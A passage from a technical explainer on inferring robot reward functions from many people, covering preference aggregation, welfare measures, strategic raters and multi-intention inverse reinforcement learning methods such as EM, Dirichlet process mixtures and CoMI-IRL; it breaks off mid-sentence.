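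The engineer can see from the fit itself that something is wrong. Solving the equations gives scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model therefore predicts that raters will choose A over B about 42% of the time, but the observed share is 60%. Comparing predicted and observed shares for each pair takes little work and reveals this failure, which a single overall accuracy figure can hide.

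C also affects the result, although no one ranks it first. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a version of the Borda count that weights each opponent by how often it is sampled for comparison. Under this version, B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the clips. An engineer who adds mediocre trajectories to the comparison set just to have more data could therefore change which good trajectory the robot prefers.

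Noise changes the outcome as well, and here it helps. If the same five raters chose by the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 5, A would win 72% of its comparisons and B about 50%. The two raters who barely prefer B to A would often pick A, while the three who strongly prefer A would almost never pick B. Their slips carry information about how much they care. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) bounds the possible damage. When raters choose by a rule of this kind, the best available mean utility is at most

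β (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times that of the Borda winner. This comes to about 2.2 at β = 1 and 5.1 at β = 5. So the guarantee gets weaker as raters get more careful. It also follows that an engineer who has collected repeated answers should train on all of them. Replacing them with each rater's majority answer looks like cleaning, but it throws away the only evidence of how strongly that rater feels.

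Robots rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models are trained on a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalise using a limited family of functions, which makes it harder to tell what rule they apply. For example, a weighted sum of speed and clearance cannot fit every possible set of scores for three paths. The Borda count is therefore a good guide to the direction of the error but not to its exact size.

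Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking learned from pooled comparisons matches mean utility if hidden context only adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every option, as when raters share an objective but judge inconsistently. They also prove that, in general, no method can recover mean utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. In their example, option a is worth 0 to everyone. Option b might be worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Its mean is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, but the raters split 50–50 between a and b in both.

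### Modelling the spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to learn a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. In the simpler of their two versions, the model gives each option a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts that raters choose a over b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Both are meant to capture disagreement that remains however much data there is, which is different from the ordinary uncertainty of a small sample.

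One test of the idea used options numbered from 0 to 1. Every rater valued an option below 0.8 at its number. Half the raters valued an option above 0.8 at twice its number, and the other half valued it at zero. The models correctly assigned a wide spread of values to the options above 0.8.

For a whole dataset, the researchers measure the share of variation in scores that the visible options explain:

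r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + mean of s²).

A low r² suggests that something unrecorded is affecting the answers. In a test on chatbot replies, some labels recorded which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. With the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two mixed together. With the ten-score version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the labels lowered r² in both versions, but there is no universal threshold, because 0.53 was the value for mixed labels in the first version and for harmlessness alone in the second. An engineer would need a baseline from raters who are known to agree.

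The system can also use the spread to choose, by taking the option with the highest low-end score instead of the highest mean. In the chatbot test, the ordinary pooled model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to draw one out. Judging replies by the bottom 1% of the ten-score version's range cut that to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. For a robot arm, a similar rule would avoid paths that most people like but a few hate.

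These models detect that opinions vary but not why, so the engineer still needs repeated answers from each rater to distinguish different aims from clips that are hard to judge. Comparisons also don't always determine how widely the scores spread. If users 1 and 2 of the cup example compared all three paths without error, every pair would split 50–50. A model that gives the paths equal mean scores fits those splits perfectly, whatever spreads it assigns, so fitting it would not reveal that both users give the middle path the same score and disagree completely about the other two.

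### Three ways to score a compromise

Suppose the engineer has somehow obtained good estimates of each user's utilities. There is still the matter of what makes one outcome better than another for the group. Three measures are common:

- The mean utility is (u₁ + … + u_n) / n. It counts a gain to anyone equally.
- The utility of the worst-off person is the smallest of u₁, …, u_n. Gains to anyone else don't count.
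- The geometric mean is (u₁ × … × u_n)^(1/n). It rewards total gains but punishes leaving anyone near zero. Economists also call it Nash welfare.

The geometric mean lies between the other two. Take three new paths for the cup.

| Path | User 1 | User 2 | Mean | Worst-off | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.3 | **0.65** | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.45 | **0.60** |
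| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.50 |

Each measure ranks a different path highest. Moving from Q to R raises user 2's score by 0.05 and lowers user 1's by 0.3, which is worthwhile only if the minimum is all that matters. In the earlier case, where the middle path scored (0.4, 0.4), the worst-off measure and the geometric mean both rank that path highest, and only the mean favors a path that serves one user at the other's expense.

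There is some evidence about whether people find it fairer to maximize the sum of everyone's benefits or the product. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked online participants which of three health-service proposals was the best compromise between three groups. When one proposal had the highest sum and another had the highest product, participants strongly preferred the one with the higher product. However, this kind of conflict arose in only about 17% of randomly generated cases. The proposals concerned waiting times and medical costs, and people may judge differently when one of the parties is physically close to a robot arm.

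A more technical argument for the geometric mean seems to me stronger for robots, were it not for a catch.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the geometric mean's choice does not change when one person's scores are all multiplied by the same number. Doubling user 2's scores in the table changes the mean's choice from P to Q and the worst-off measure's choice from R to Q, but the geometric mean still chooses Q. This matters because the scale of an inferred reward is mostly guesswork. Under the choice rule, a careful rater with mild preferences produces the same data as a careless rater with strong ones.

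The geometric mean depends on where zero is set. If both people score the middle path 0.4, its geometric mean is 0.4 and the close path's is 0. Adding 1 to every score changes these to 1.4 and 1.414, so the close path wins. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) gives the usual remedy, which is to measure each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement. In the cup example, having no agreement might mean fetching the cup themselves.

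Calculating the worst-off measure or the geometric mean requires knowing what each party wants. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) therefore learns a separate reward for each party and applies the welfare measure only when choosing the shared policy. An engineer who has merged everyone's data without recording who supplied it can't do this. Even when everyone gets the same policy, it is often better to keep their rewards separate until the last step.

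### Why teachers may exaggerate

Raters can gain by giving false answers, just as user 1 could gain by overstating a wish for speed. In the five-rater example, the three who prefer A get B, which is worth only 0.2 to them. If two of them pretended to rank B below C, B would drop to 5 points and A would win with 6. The lie raises the group's mean utility in this example, but it need not in general.

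Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single strategic rater can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, one rater disagrees with all the others and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. They also prove that any method that makes honesty always best for each of k raters can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof uses the classic voting theorem that a rule nobody can manipulate must either let one person decide or restrict the outcome to two options.

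Their partial remedy is to fit each rater's weights separately and take the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. If three users' weights on clearance are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the third reports 10 instead, the mean rises from 0.5 to 3.5 but the median stays at 0.5. With two users the median is the midpoint, so it protects neither of them. The guarantee also assumes that the robot can set each feature independently, which it can't do in the cup example because going faster means passing closer.

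Fickinger and colleagues study the same problem for demonstrators. In a multi-principal assistance game, one robot acts for several people whose rewards it does not know. It tries to maximise their combined welfare, while each person tries to maximise their own. If the robot matches the average features of the demonstrations, a person can choose a demonstration that pulls the average towards what they want. With two users, user 1 should aim for twice the features they want minus the features user 2 shows. If user 1 wants (1, 0) and user 2 shows (0, 1), the target is 2 × (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (2, −1), a speed of 2 and a clearance of −1. User 1 cannot demonstrate negative clearance, but can get as near to the target as the arm allows. The researchers show that a computer can find the best such demonstration quickly, so computational difficulty does not prevent this manipulation.

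Their way out is to make false demonstrations costly. Suppose the demonstrations are real work, so that user 1 has to drink the coffee that arrives by the demonstrated path. The person then maximises

c × (reward from their own demonstration) + (reward from the robot's later behaviour),

where c is how much the demonstration matters to them relative to what the robot does afterwards. In a task with a single choice, a false demonstration costs user 1 at least 0.3c, because the next-best path is worth 0.7 instead of 1. The most user 1 could gain from the robot is 1. So if c is above about 3.3, lying cannot pay, whatever anyone else does.

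Smaller values of c also help. Fickinger and colleagues find that in a vote with three voters and three options, the share of preferences that give a voter a reason to be strategic falls from 1/3 at c = 0 to 1/9 at c = 1. But in their simulated grid world, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when c was above about 100. Fickinger and colleagues note in an earlier version of the work that c rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts afterwards. Ten demonstrations followed by a thousand deliveries would put c near 0.01. The method suits a robot that people keep steering by hand as part of their daily work. It helps much less with a robot that learns in an afternoon and runs for years, and it doesn't help with raters, who lose nothing by clicking on a false answer.

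Even if people demonstrated their favourite actions honestly, the robot would not learn of a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting each person choose actions repeatedly, with the robot carrying out a choice only the first time that person makes it. This gives people a reason to choose their second and third favourites, so the robot learns those too.

These results all come from theory and simulation. Two members of a household who can see each other's demonstrations may not want to exaggerate, or may do it so clumsily that everyone notices. The incentive to exaggerate is probably stronger when the raters are strangers and the robot's behaviour affects their working day.

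### When one objective is enough

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) make the best theoretical case for pooling in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*. They assume that each teacher's weights equal a shared set of true weights plus random noise, and that each teacher acts optimally for their own weights. Under these assumptions, an IRL method that matches the average features of everyone's demonstrations does about as well as copying a teacher picked at random. If the noise is small, this is close to optimal under the true weights. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case. In one of their constructions, one of three actions is better than the others under the true weights, but each is optimal for a third of the teachers, and no amount of data shows which one is better.

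With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, the guarantee's formula requires about 53,000 teachers to come within 1 point of the random-teacher benchmark, on a scale where total reward can reach about 14. That many teachers is sufficient but not necessary, and real projects should need far fewer. The assumption about noise matters more. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that if teachers' rewards diverge wildly, the pooled policy may not represent coherent behaviour. Users 1 and 2 do not fit the assumption, because their rewards are not noisy versions of a shared reward.

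Between those extremes, pooling trades one error for another. Suppose two users each give m demonstrations, a single demonstration estimates a weight with a typical error of s, and the users' true weights differ by d. Separate estimates have a mean squared error of s²/m. The pooled estimate has s²/(2m) from noise, because it uses twice the data, plus d²/4 because it lands halfway between the two users. Pooling is more accurate when

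d < s √(2/m).

With s = 0.5, this means a difference below 0.25 for eight demonstrations each, and below 0.1 for 50 each. An engineer with very little data can therefore have good reason to pool people who differ and separate them later. The resulting loss of accuracy with real raters needs to be measured.

One policy is also easier to test than several. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than 1% of the time, an engineer needs about 300 trials without a failure. Five separate policies need about 1,500, and the trials must be repeated after every software update. A small team working on an assistive arm may choose a single policy for this reason, before considering anyone's preferences.

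Safety limits are the rules that most clearly should apply to everyone. A maximum speed near a person's face, or a rule against tilting a full cup, should not be a weight that gets averaged with someone's preference for speed. The engineer can instead impose such limits on the set of allowed paths before calculating any reward. If the close path breaks the clearance limit, the arm cannot take it, however many times user 1 has demonstrated it. The limits work equally well for a robot with several objectives, so an engineer can share the safety rules and their tests across users without giving everyone the same path.

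## Inferring several reward functions from unlabelled demonstrations

A robot that learns several reward functions has to work out which demonstrations belong to which one. Grouping demonstrations by person works only if each person wants the same thing every time, and many recordings don't identify the demonstrator. Multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the groups and their reward functions together, from the trajectories alone.

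The problem is circular because the engineer knows neither the rewards nor which trajectories share one. Knowing the groups would let the engineer recover each reward with ordinary IRL, but finding the groups requires knowing the rewards, so that the choice rule can show which one best explains each trajectory. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues addressed this with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit a statistical model when part of the data is missing, in this case the group labels.

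### Guess, assign, refit

The engineer chooses the number of reward functions, K, and the algorithm starts with K sets of random weights. The sets must differ, because if they were identical, every trajectory would fit all of them equally well and refitting would keep them identical.

The algorithm then alternates between two steps. In the first, it computes the probability that trajectory i came from reward j:

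z_ij = ρ_j Π π_j(a | s) / Σ_k ρ_k Π π_k(a | s).

Here π_j(a | s) is the probability that a person with reward j takes action a in state s, each product runs over the steps of the trajectory, and ρ_j is the current estimate of reward j's share of all trajectories.

Take a trajectory with three steps. Each step has probability 0.8 under reward 1 and 0.5 under reward 2, and the two rewards have equal shares. The products are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.5³ = 0.125, so the probability that the trajectory came from reward 1 is

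0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125) ≈ 0.80.

If reward 1's share were only 0.2, the same trajectory would come out at about 0.51.

In the second step, the algorithm sets each share ρ_j to the average of z_ij over all trajectories and refits each reward by ordinary IRL. It weights each trajectory by z_ij when refitting reward j, so the example trajectory counts 0.80 towards reward 1 and 0.20 towards reward 2. The new rewards change the probabilities, so the algorithm repeats both steps until little changes. The same two steps can group people in assembly tasks or fit several rewards to raters' rankings.

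Longer trajectories can be assigned to a reward function with much more certainty. With ten such steps instead of three, the probability of reward 1 is 99%. That figure is too high if the steps are not independent. A demonstrator with a habit of swinging wide may show it at all ten steps, and the formula then counts that one habit as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Very short demonstrations, by contrast, can make two users indistinguishable from one, as in the cup example. If each trip with the cup is a single choice among the three paths and β = 5, equal numbers of trips by user 1 and user 2 would be about 41% close, 18% middle and 41% wide. One imaginary user with the weights that pooling gave earlier, about −0.4 on each feature, would produce the same shares, so no number of separate, unlabelled trips can distinguish the two explanations.

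Pairs of trips by the same person can distinguish two real users from one imaginary user. If there are two real users, each takes the close path once and the wide path once in less than 1% of pairs. The imaginary user would do so in about a third of pairs. So an engineer who knows who made each trip should multiply the probabilities across all that person's trips before assigning the trips to a reward function, unless the person's wishes are likely to change from one occasion to the next.

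### A grid world and a highway

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a puddle grid like the one they used for a single demonstrator. One simulated expert supplied five trajectories that avoided the puddles, and another supplied seven that ignored them. The researchers set K to 5, more than they needed, and the algorithm returned two distinct policies and three duplicates of them.

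The puddle-ignoring expert produced one trajectory that could have come from either expert, and after the first round the algorithm gave it a 0.3 probability of belonging to the other expert. Ambiguous trajectories like this one are a good reason to keep the probabilities instead of assigning each trajectory to a single group. However, the researchers identified the two experts among the five groups by hand, which is easy with 12 trajectories in a tiny grid but would be harder with hundreds of arm movements.

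Their second test used a simulated car on a busy three-lane highway, with an off-road lane on each side. One person drove in four assigned roles:

| Role | Other cars | Going off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Avoids them | Avoids it |
| Student | Avoids them | Doesn't mind |
| Demolition | Hits every one | Avoids it |
| Nasty | Hits every one | Doesn't mind |

The algorithm grouped these drives with K set to 6. The researchers then gave it a new drive in the student role and scored the resulting policy by the student's reward. It beat both a learner that used the new drive alone and one that merged all the drives as if they came from one driver. This is direct evidence against pooling, but the drives were easy to tell apart. The aims were about as opposed as they could be, and a person told to hit every car will behave more consistently than one who mildly prefers to keep more distance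 from other cars.

### Acting for someone new

Once the algorithm has its groups, a newcomer's first trajectory updates the probability of each reward by the same formula. The robot still has to choose a policy, and the best one, as in the earlier case of a single unknown user, is optimal for the probability-weighted average of the rewards. To see why, suppose policy π takes action a in state s a fraction f_π(s, a) of the time. Its expected reward, over all the rewards the newcomer might have, is

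Σ_j P(j) Σ f_π(s, a) r_j(s, a) = Σ f_π(s, a) [Σ_j P(j) r_j(s, a)],

where P(j) is the probability of reward j and the unmarked sums run over states and actions. The bracket on the right is that average, so the robot has only one ordinary planning problem to solve.

This brings back the compromise whenever the robot is unsure. Suppose reward 1 has user 1's weights from the cup example, reward 2 has user 2's, and a new user demonstrates steps like those in the calculation above.

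| Steps seen | Probability of reward 1 | Close path | Middle path | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Middle |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.70 | Middle |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | Close |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Close |

The middle two columns give each path's expected reward. Below the 70% threshold worked out earlier, the robot takes the middle path, which is not the best under either reward it has learned. So a robot that has learned several rewards treats people differently only when its evidence about the person in front of it is strong enough.

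The rule is right for a robot that must act now and will learn nothing more. It also assumes that the fitted rewards share a scale. That assumption is much less safe, because consistent demonstrators get larger weights than careless ones. If the weights for user 1's group were fitted as (2, 0) rather than (1, 0), the robot would take the close path once it was 54% sure of reward 1, instead of 70%. Rescaling each reward so that its best path scores 1 and its worst scores 0 removes this effect, but it assumes that everyone cares equally about which path the robot takes.

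### Letting the data set the number of rewards

Choosing K, the number of groups, is awkward when the engineer doesn't know how many aims the demonstrators have. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim (2012) replaced a fixed K with a Dirichlet process mixture, which always leaves some probability that a demonstration belongs to a new group.

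The usual picture is a Chinese restaurant with unlimited tables. Each arriving customer tends to join a table that is already popular but sometimes starts a new one. With M trajectories in total, the probability before looking at trajectory m itself is

- n_k / (M − 1 + α) for joining group k, which has n_k other trajectories, and
- α / (M − 1 + α) for starting a new group.

If 11 trajectories are already in groups of six and five, and α = 1, the twelfth has a prior probability of 6/12 of joining the first group, 5/12 of joining the second and 1/12 of starting a new one. The algorithm combines these probabilities with how well each reward explains the trajectory, and moves the trajectory if another group fits it better. It repeats this over the whole dataset many times.

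A lone dissenter is more likely to get a separate group under this rule than the prior might suggest. If 99 trajectories sit in one group, the hundredth starts with only a 1% chance of being separate. But if a different reward explains it better than the group's reward does, by the same ratio of 0.8 to 0.5 at each step as in the example above, ten steps are enough to make the separate group more likely. Finding that reward is harder. Choi and Kim's algorithm draws each new group's weights at random from the prior, and with many features a random draw will seldom fit any demonstrator well.

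The engineer still has to choose α, which influences the number of groups that K used to set. Setting α = 1 implies an expected three groups among 12 trajectories and five among 100, before the algorithm uses any data on behaviour. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) tested different values of α in grid worlds with three true rewards. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values gave too few rewards and higher values gave too many, and both made the learned policies worse.

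The method also relaxes the assumption that a reward is a weighted sum of features the engineer chose. One neural network, shared by all the groups, turns the raw features into more useful ones, and each group has its own small set of weights on those learned features. This suits people who notice the same things but value them differently. If user 1 and user 2 both care about the gap between the arm and the chair, data from both can train the network to measure it.

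Choi and Kim also treat newcomers differently. The 2011 rule assumes that a newcomer has one of the rewards already found. Their rule gives a prior probability of α / (α + M) that the newcomer has a new reward, where M is the number of earlier trajectories. Suppose there are 12 earlier trajectories, α = 1, and each of the newcomer's three steps has probability 0.2 under every known reward but 0.8 under a new one. The probability that the newcomer has a new reward is then about 84%. However, the calculation is biased towards new rewards, because Choi and Kim use the new reward that best fits the newcomer's own trajectory, and almost any behaviour looks likely under a reward fitted to it.

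### Fits that settle in the wrong place

Each round of EM improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the process can stop at a grouping that no small change improves, even when a very different grouping would fit much better. Choi and Kim encountered this problem in their highway simulator. Three simulated drivers supplied three trajectories each. One driver preferred the left lane at high speed, another preferred the right lane at high speed, and the third preferred to go slower and hit other cars.

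| Method | Average reward lost | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward for every trajectory | 0.52 | – |
| EM with K = 3 | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM with K = 6 | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 0.35 | 3.3 |

The loss is how much worse a driver would fare, measured by their own true reward, if the car followed the learned reward. EM with the right number of rewards, K, had almost nine times the loss it had without grouping, since it often merged two drivers into one. Extra rewards reduced the loss, which supports the 2011 practice of setting K too high and discarding the duplicates.

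Choi and Kim collected three games of *Mario Bros.* from each of four players, some of whom chased coins or enemies and some of whom avoided them. Even with 100 restarts, EM mixed up the players and used only three groups, whether it was allowed four or eight. The Dirichlet process mixture misplaced only one of the 12 games, although it also split one player's games between two groups.

The usual remedy for a bad fit is to restart EM and keep the run that makes the data most likely. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found in *LiMIIRL* that this can fail, because runs with nearly the same likelihood can have very different rewards. They proposed a warm start instead. An ordinary clustering algorithm first groups the trajectories by their total features, such as the distance covered on each kind of ground, and EM starts from those groups.

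They tested this on a grid where each of three kinds of traveller preferred a different terrain, with 100 demonstrations and 100 repetitions.

| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Misfit to new data | Grouping error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.1 | 0.13 | 6.8 |
| Warm start | 3.4 | 19.7 | 0.03 | 3.7 |
| True labels supplied | – | 19.7 | 0.04 | 3.7 |

Lower is better in every column. The random starts fitted new data almost as well as the others but had nearly twice the reward error. The warm start did as well as a method that was given the true groups.

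The warm start depends on the groups being roughly separate in their total features. Snoswell and colleagues prove that the starting point is then close to a stable solution, but they report that real taxi data from Porto badly violated this assumption. On that data, the simplest version, which uses each group's average features as its weights, saved no time. A version that fitted a reward to each group before starting EM still needed fewer rounds than a random start. Nobody knows the drivers' true groups, so this shows only that the method got faster.

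An engineer who recorded who gave each demonstration can compare the inferred groups with those records, provided the records weren't used in the fit. If each person's trajectories fall mostly in one group, the groups probably reflect something about the people. If everyone's trajectories are spread evenly across the groups, the groups may reflect the occasion, the starting position or nothing at all.

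### Steps that everyone shares

People who disagree about the route all begin by lifting the mug off the same shelf. This is easy to handle with EM on whole trajectories, because a step that is equally likely under every reward multiplies the trajectory's likelihood under each reward by the same number and so doesn't affect the assignment.

Many newer methods don't compute these products. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most multi-intention methods, including IRL with EM, can handle only discrete states, such as the squares of a grid, but a robot arm moves through continuous positions. InfoGAIL is a popular alternative for such cases. It trains a policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrators'. The policy also receives a code that represents one intention, and its reward is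 higher when another network can predict the code from the policy's actions.

That extra reward causes problems on steps that several intentions share, as Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) explain in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*. For example, three drivers bound for different towns use the same road until the first exit, and nobody can guess their destinations from how they drive on it. Bighashdel et al. prove that with perfect training, a correctly copied action shared by n intentions loses λ log n of reward, where λ is the weight on how easily the intention can be guessed. The policy therefore has an incentive to drive oddly on the shared road to reveal where it is going.

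Their alternative, EM-GAIL, brings back the assignment step and judges each action against the demonstrations of its own intention, so sharing costs nothing. On a simulated arm that reached for one of several balls, they measured how often each method assigned the experts' actions to the right intention:

| Number of balls | InfoGAIL | EM-GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 97.1% |
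| 4 | 52.4% | 96.8% |

The choice of method hardly matters with two balls, but it matters more as the demonstrations overlap more. Overlap is normal in manipulation, where every demonstrator has to grasp the same handle. EM-GAIL still requires the number of intentions as an input.

### One worker, several techniques

So far each trajectory has had a single reward, but the person demonstrating may change objectives. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, watched people sort onions on a processing line at a farm. Workers sometimes picked up a few onions and inspected them. At other times they rolled the onions in place to expose more of the surface, which let them check more onions but less accurately. A worker may use both techniques in one shift, so grouping the data by worker would not separate the techniques.

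The researchers combined Dirichlet process clustering with a form of IRL that scores whole trajectories, and added a term that favours fewer groups. In simulation, a robot arm learned to sort onions by both picking and rolling them, with few mistakes, although one of the learned behaviours still needed work. The two methods could reflect different priorities, accuracy and speed, or the same priorities on a slow belt and a fast one. If belt speed explains the switch, it should be one of the robot's inputs, and a single reward function is enough.

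People can also change aims partway through a trajectory. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) assign a reward function to each step instead of each trajectory. A small network with a memory of the trajectory so far predicts which intention is active, and the algorithm multiplies that prediction by how well each reward function explains the current action. The memory matters when a switch depends on accumulated events, as in one test where a simulated traveller was more likely to give up on a goal the more often it had hit a barrier.

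The method also divided the demonstrations in BridgeData V2, a large collection in which people steered a robot arm remotely, into four phases: approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. These phases are useful for understanding a task, but they don't reveal disagreement, because everyone who moves an object has to approach, grasp and carry it. User 1 and user 2 would show the same phases in the same order. An engineer would have to compare how they carry the mug to find the difference between them.

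### Clustering the behaviour first

All these methods start by inferring which reward could have produced a trajectory. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) presents CoMI-IRL, which instead first groups trajectories that look alike and then fits a reward to each group.

A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers. In training, each trajectory passes through the network twice, with different parts switched off at random. The network learns to give the two passes similar numbers and other trajectories different ones. It also learns to match short segments to the trajectories they came from. The program then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and looks for tightly connected groups, so the engineer doesn't have to set K, the number of groups. It runs ordinary IRL on each group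 separately.

Mone and colleagues compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL, a method based on InfoGAIL that must be given K and a few labelled demonstrations in advance. The scores below measure how well the groups match the true ones, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

| Simulated robot | True number of behaviours | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct K | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
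| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Pusher (arm pushing a cylinder) | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Walker (two legs) | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

CoMI-IRL did at least as well on every test, without labels or a known K. Some of these tests are easy. A standard clustering program given the correct K and the raw trajectories also scored 1.00 on Pusher and Hopper. The results on Reacher and Walker are more informative because the raw trajectories overlap in those two.

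Separating the two stages also lets an engineer inspect the groups before fitting any reward functions. When a combined method fails, it is hard to tell whether the grouping or the reward went wrong. But the demonstrations all came from trained policies, 100 from each, rather than from people. Mone and colleagues expect people's differences to be subtler. They also say that groups of very unequal size are harder to detect, which matters to an engineer looking for a small minority among the demonstrators.

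### Does similar behaviour mean a shared aim?

CoMI-IRL assumes that people who move alike want the same thing. Its results on Reacher show one way this assumption can fail. The arm had six targets, but the method found 12 groups because it split the trajectories for each target by whether the elbow bent up or down. The true reward depended only on how close the fingertip came to the target, so both groups for each target had the same aim.

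The split made the learned rewards less accurate. Mone and colleagues measured each learned reward's distance from the true one, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst. The separate CoMI-IRL rewards averaged 0.71, against 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with K = 6. Each CoMI-IRL reward penalised the other elbow position, which the true reward does not do. When the researchers combined the two rewards for the same target by taking the higher score, the distance fell to 0.54.

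They see the extra groups as an advantage, since a user could now choose an elbow position. That is fair if someone cares where the elbow is, as a person sitting beside the arm might. If nobody does, the robot has mistaken a habit for a preference, and each reward function is learned from half the available data. Merging the groups again requires knowing which ones share a target.

Ordinary inconsistency can cause the same kind of split. User 1 usually takes the close path but sometimes the middle one. A method that groups by motion would probably put those trips in different clusters and infer from the middle-path cluster a reward in which user 1 likes clearance. EM can fit both kinds of trip with one reward because the choice rule allows for such lapses.

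A behaviour-first method has even more trouble when the room changes. Someone who wants the arm kept well away from a chair may steer it to the left in one kitchen and to the right in another. The motions look very different, but the same weight on clearance explains both. Mone and colleagues tested each simulated robot in one setting, so their results don't cover this case.

Every method in this section can also fail in the opposite way, when two different aims produce the same behaviour. Suppose two people both choose the wide path. One feels uneasy near the arm, while the other has a laptop beside the chair and worries about spills. In that room, a path that goes farther from the person also goes farther from the laptop. A given path therefore gets the same score whether the reward puts all its weight on one feature, puts it all on the other, or splits it between them. *Multi-Objective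 Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that even a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The noisy choice rule excludes the zero reward, since someone with no preferences would choose at random, but it cannot determine how much each feature matters when the two always change together.

So a cluster with a well-fitting reward may still contain people who will disagree once the furniture moves. More demonstrations with the same layout won't reveal that disagreement, but one extra demonstration from each person with the laptop on the other side of the table probably would.

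## Sorting people into types and recognising a newcomer's type

Fitting a reward function from scratch for every new user takes more demonstrations than most people are willing to give. If earlier users are sorted into a few types, meaning groups whose behaviour a single model explains, the robot only has to work out which type a newcomer belongs to. A handful of the newcomer's actions can be enough for that, provided the types are real and the newcomer belongs to one of them.

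*Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) develops this approach for an industrial robot that shares a job with a person. The procedure sorts recorded action sequences into types, learns a reward for each type, and plans the robot's actions while the newcomer's type is still uncertain.

### From action sequences to types

The sequences have to show what each person wants the robot to do, so in one task the researchers had people switch roles with the robot. Suppose the job is to place three screws and drill each one. One worker places all three before drilling any, and another drills each screw right after placing it. Counting how often each action follows another is enough to tell them apart. After placing a screw, the first worker places another two times out of three, while the second always drills. A transition matrix is a table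 of these probabilities, with a row and a column for every action.

The algorithm starts with k random matrices, one for each type, and improves them by expectation-maximisation. Unlike the earlier version, it assigns each sequence entirely to the matrix that makes it most likely, even if another fits almost equally well. It then updates the matrices by recounting the transitions within each group, and repeats both steps every round.

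Counting is quick, but a transition matrix records only consecutive pairs of actions. It also gives zero probability to any transition that nobody in the group made, so a newcomer who makes even one such transition can never be matched to that group. The usual fix is to add a small number to every count.

Extra types nearly always improve the fit, so the researchers chose k by the Bayesian information criterion, which charges for every extra parameter:

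BIC = log-likelihood − (K/2) ln n,

where K is the number of free parameters and n the number of sequences. The k with the highest value wins. With |A| possible actions, each type adds |A|(|A| − 1) parameters. For six actions that is 30, and with 54 sequences the charge comes to about 60 per type. To pay for itself, an extra type must make each sequence about three times as likely on average.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tried every number of types k from 2 to 10, with 20 random starts for each, so they could not have found that everyone was of one type. An engineer who does not know whether people differ should start the search at k = 1.

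Inverse reinforcement learning then fits a reward function to each type's demonstrations. A newcomer who has given the robot very few demonstrations still gets a reward function based on everyone of the same type.

### Planning when the type is hidden

The robot starts with a belief, such as 0.5 for each of two types, and updates it after every observation in the same way that multi-intention IRL updates the probability of each reward. If the first observation is three times as likely under one type as under the other, the belief in that type rises to

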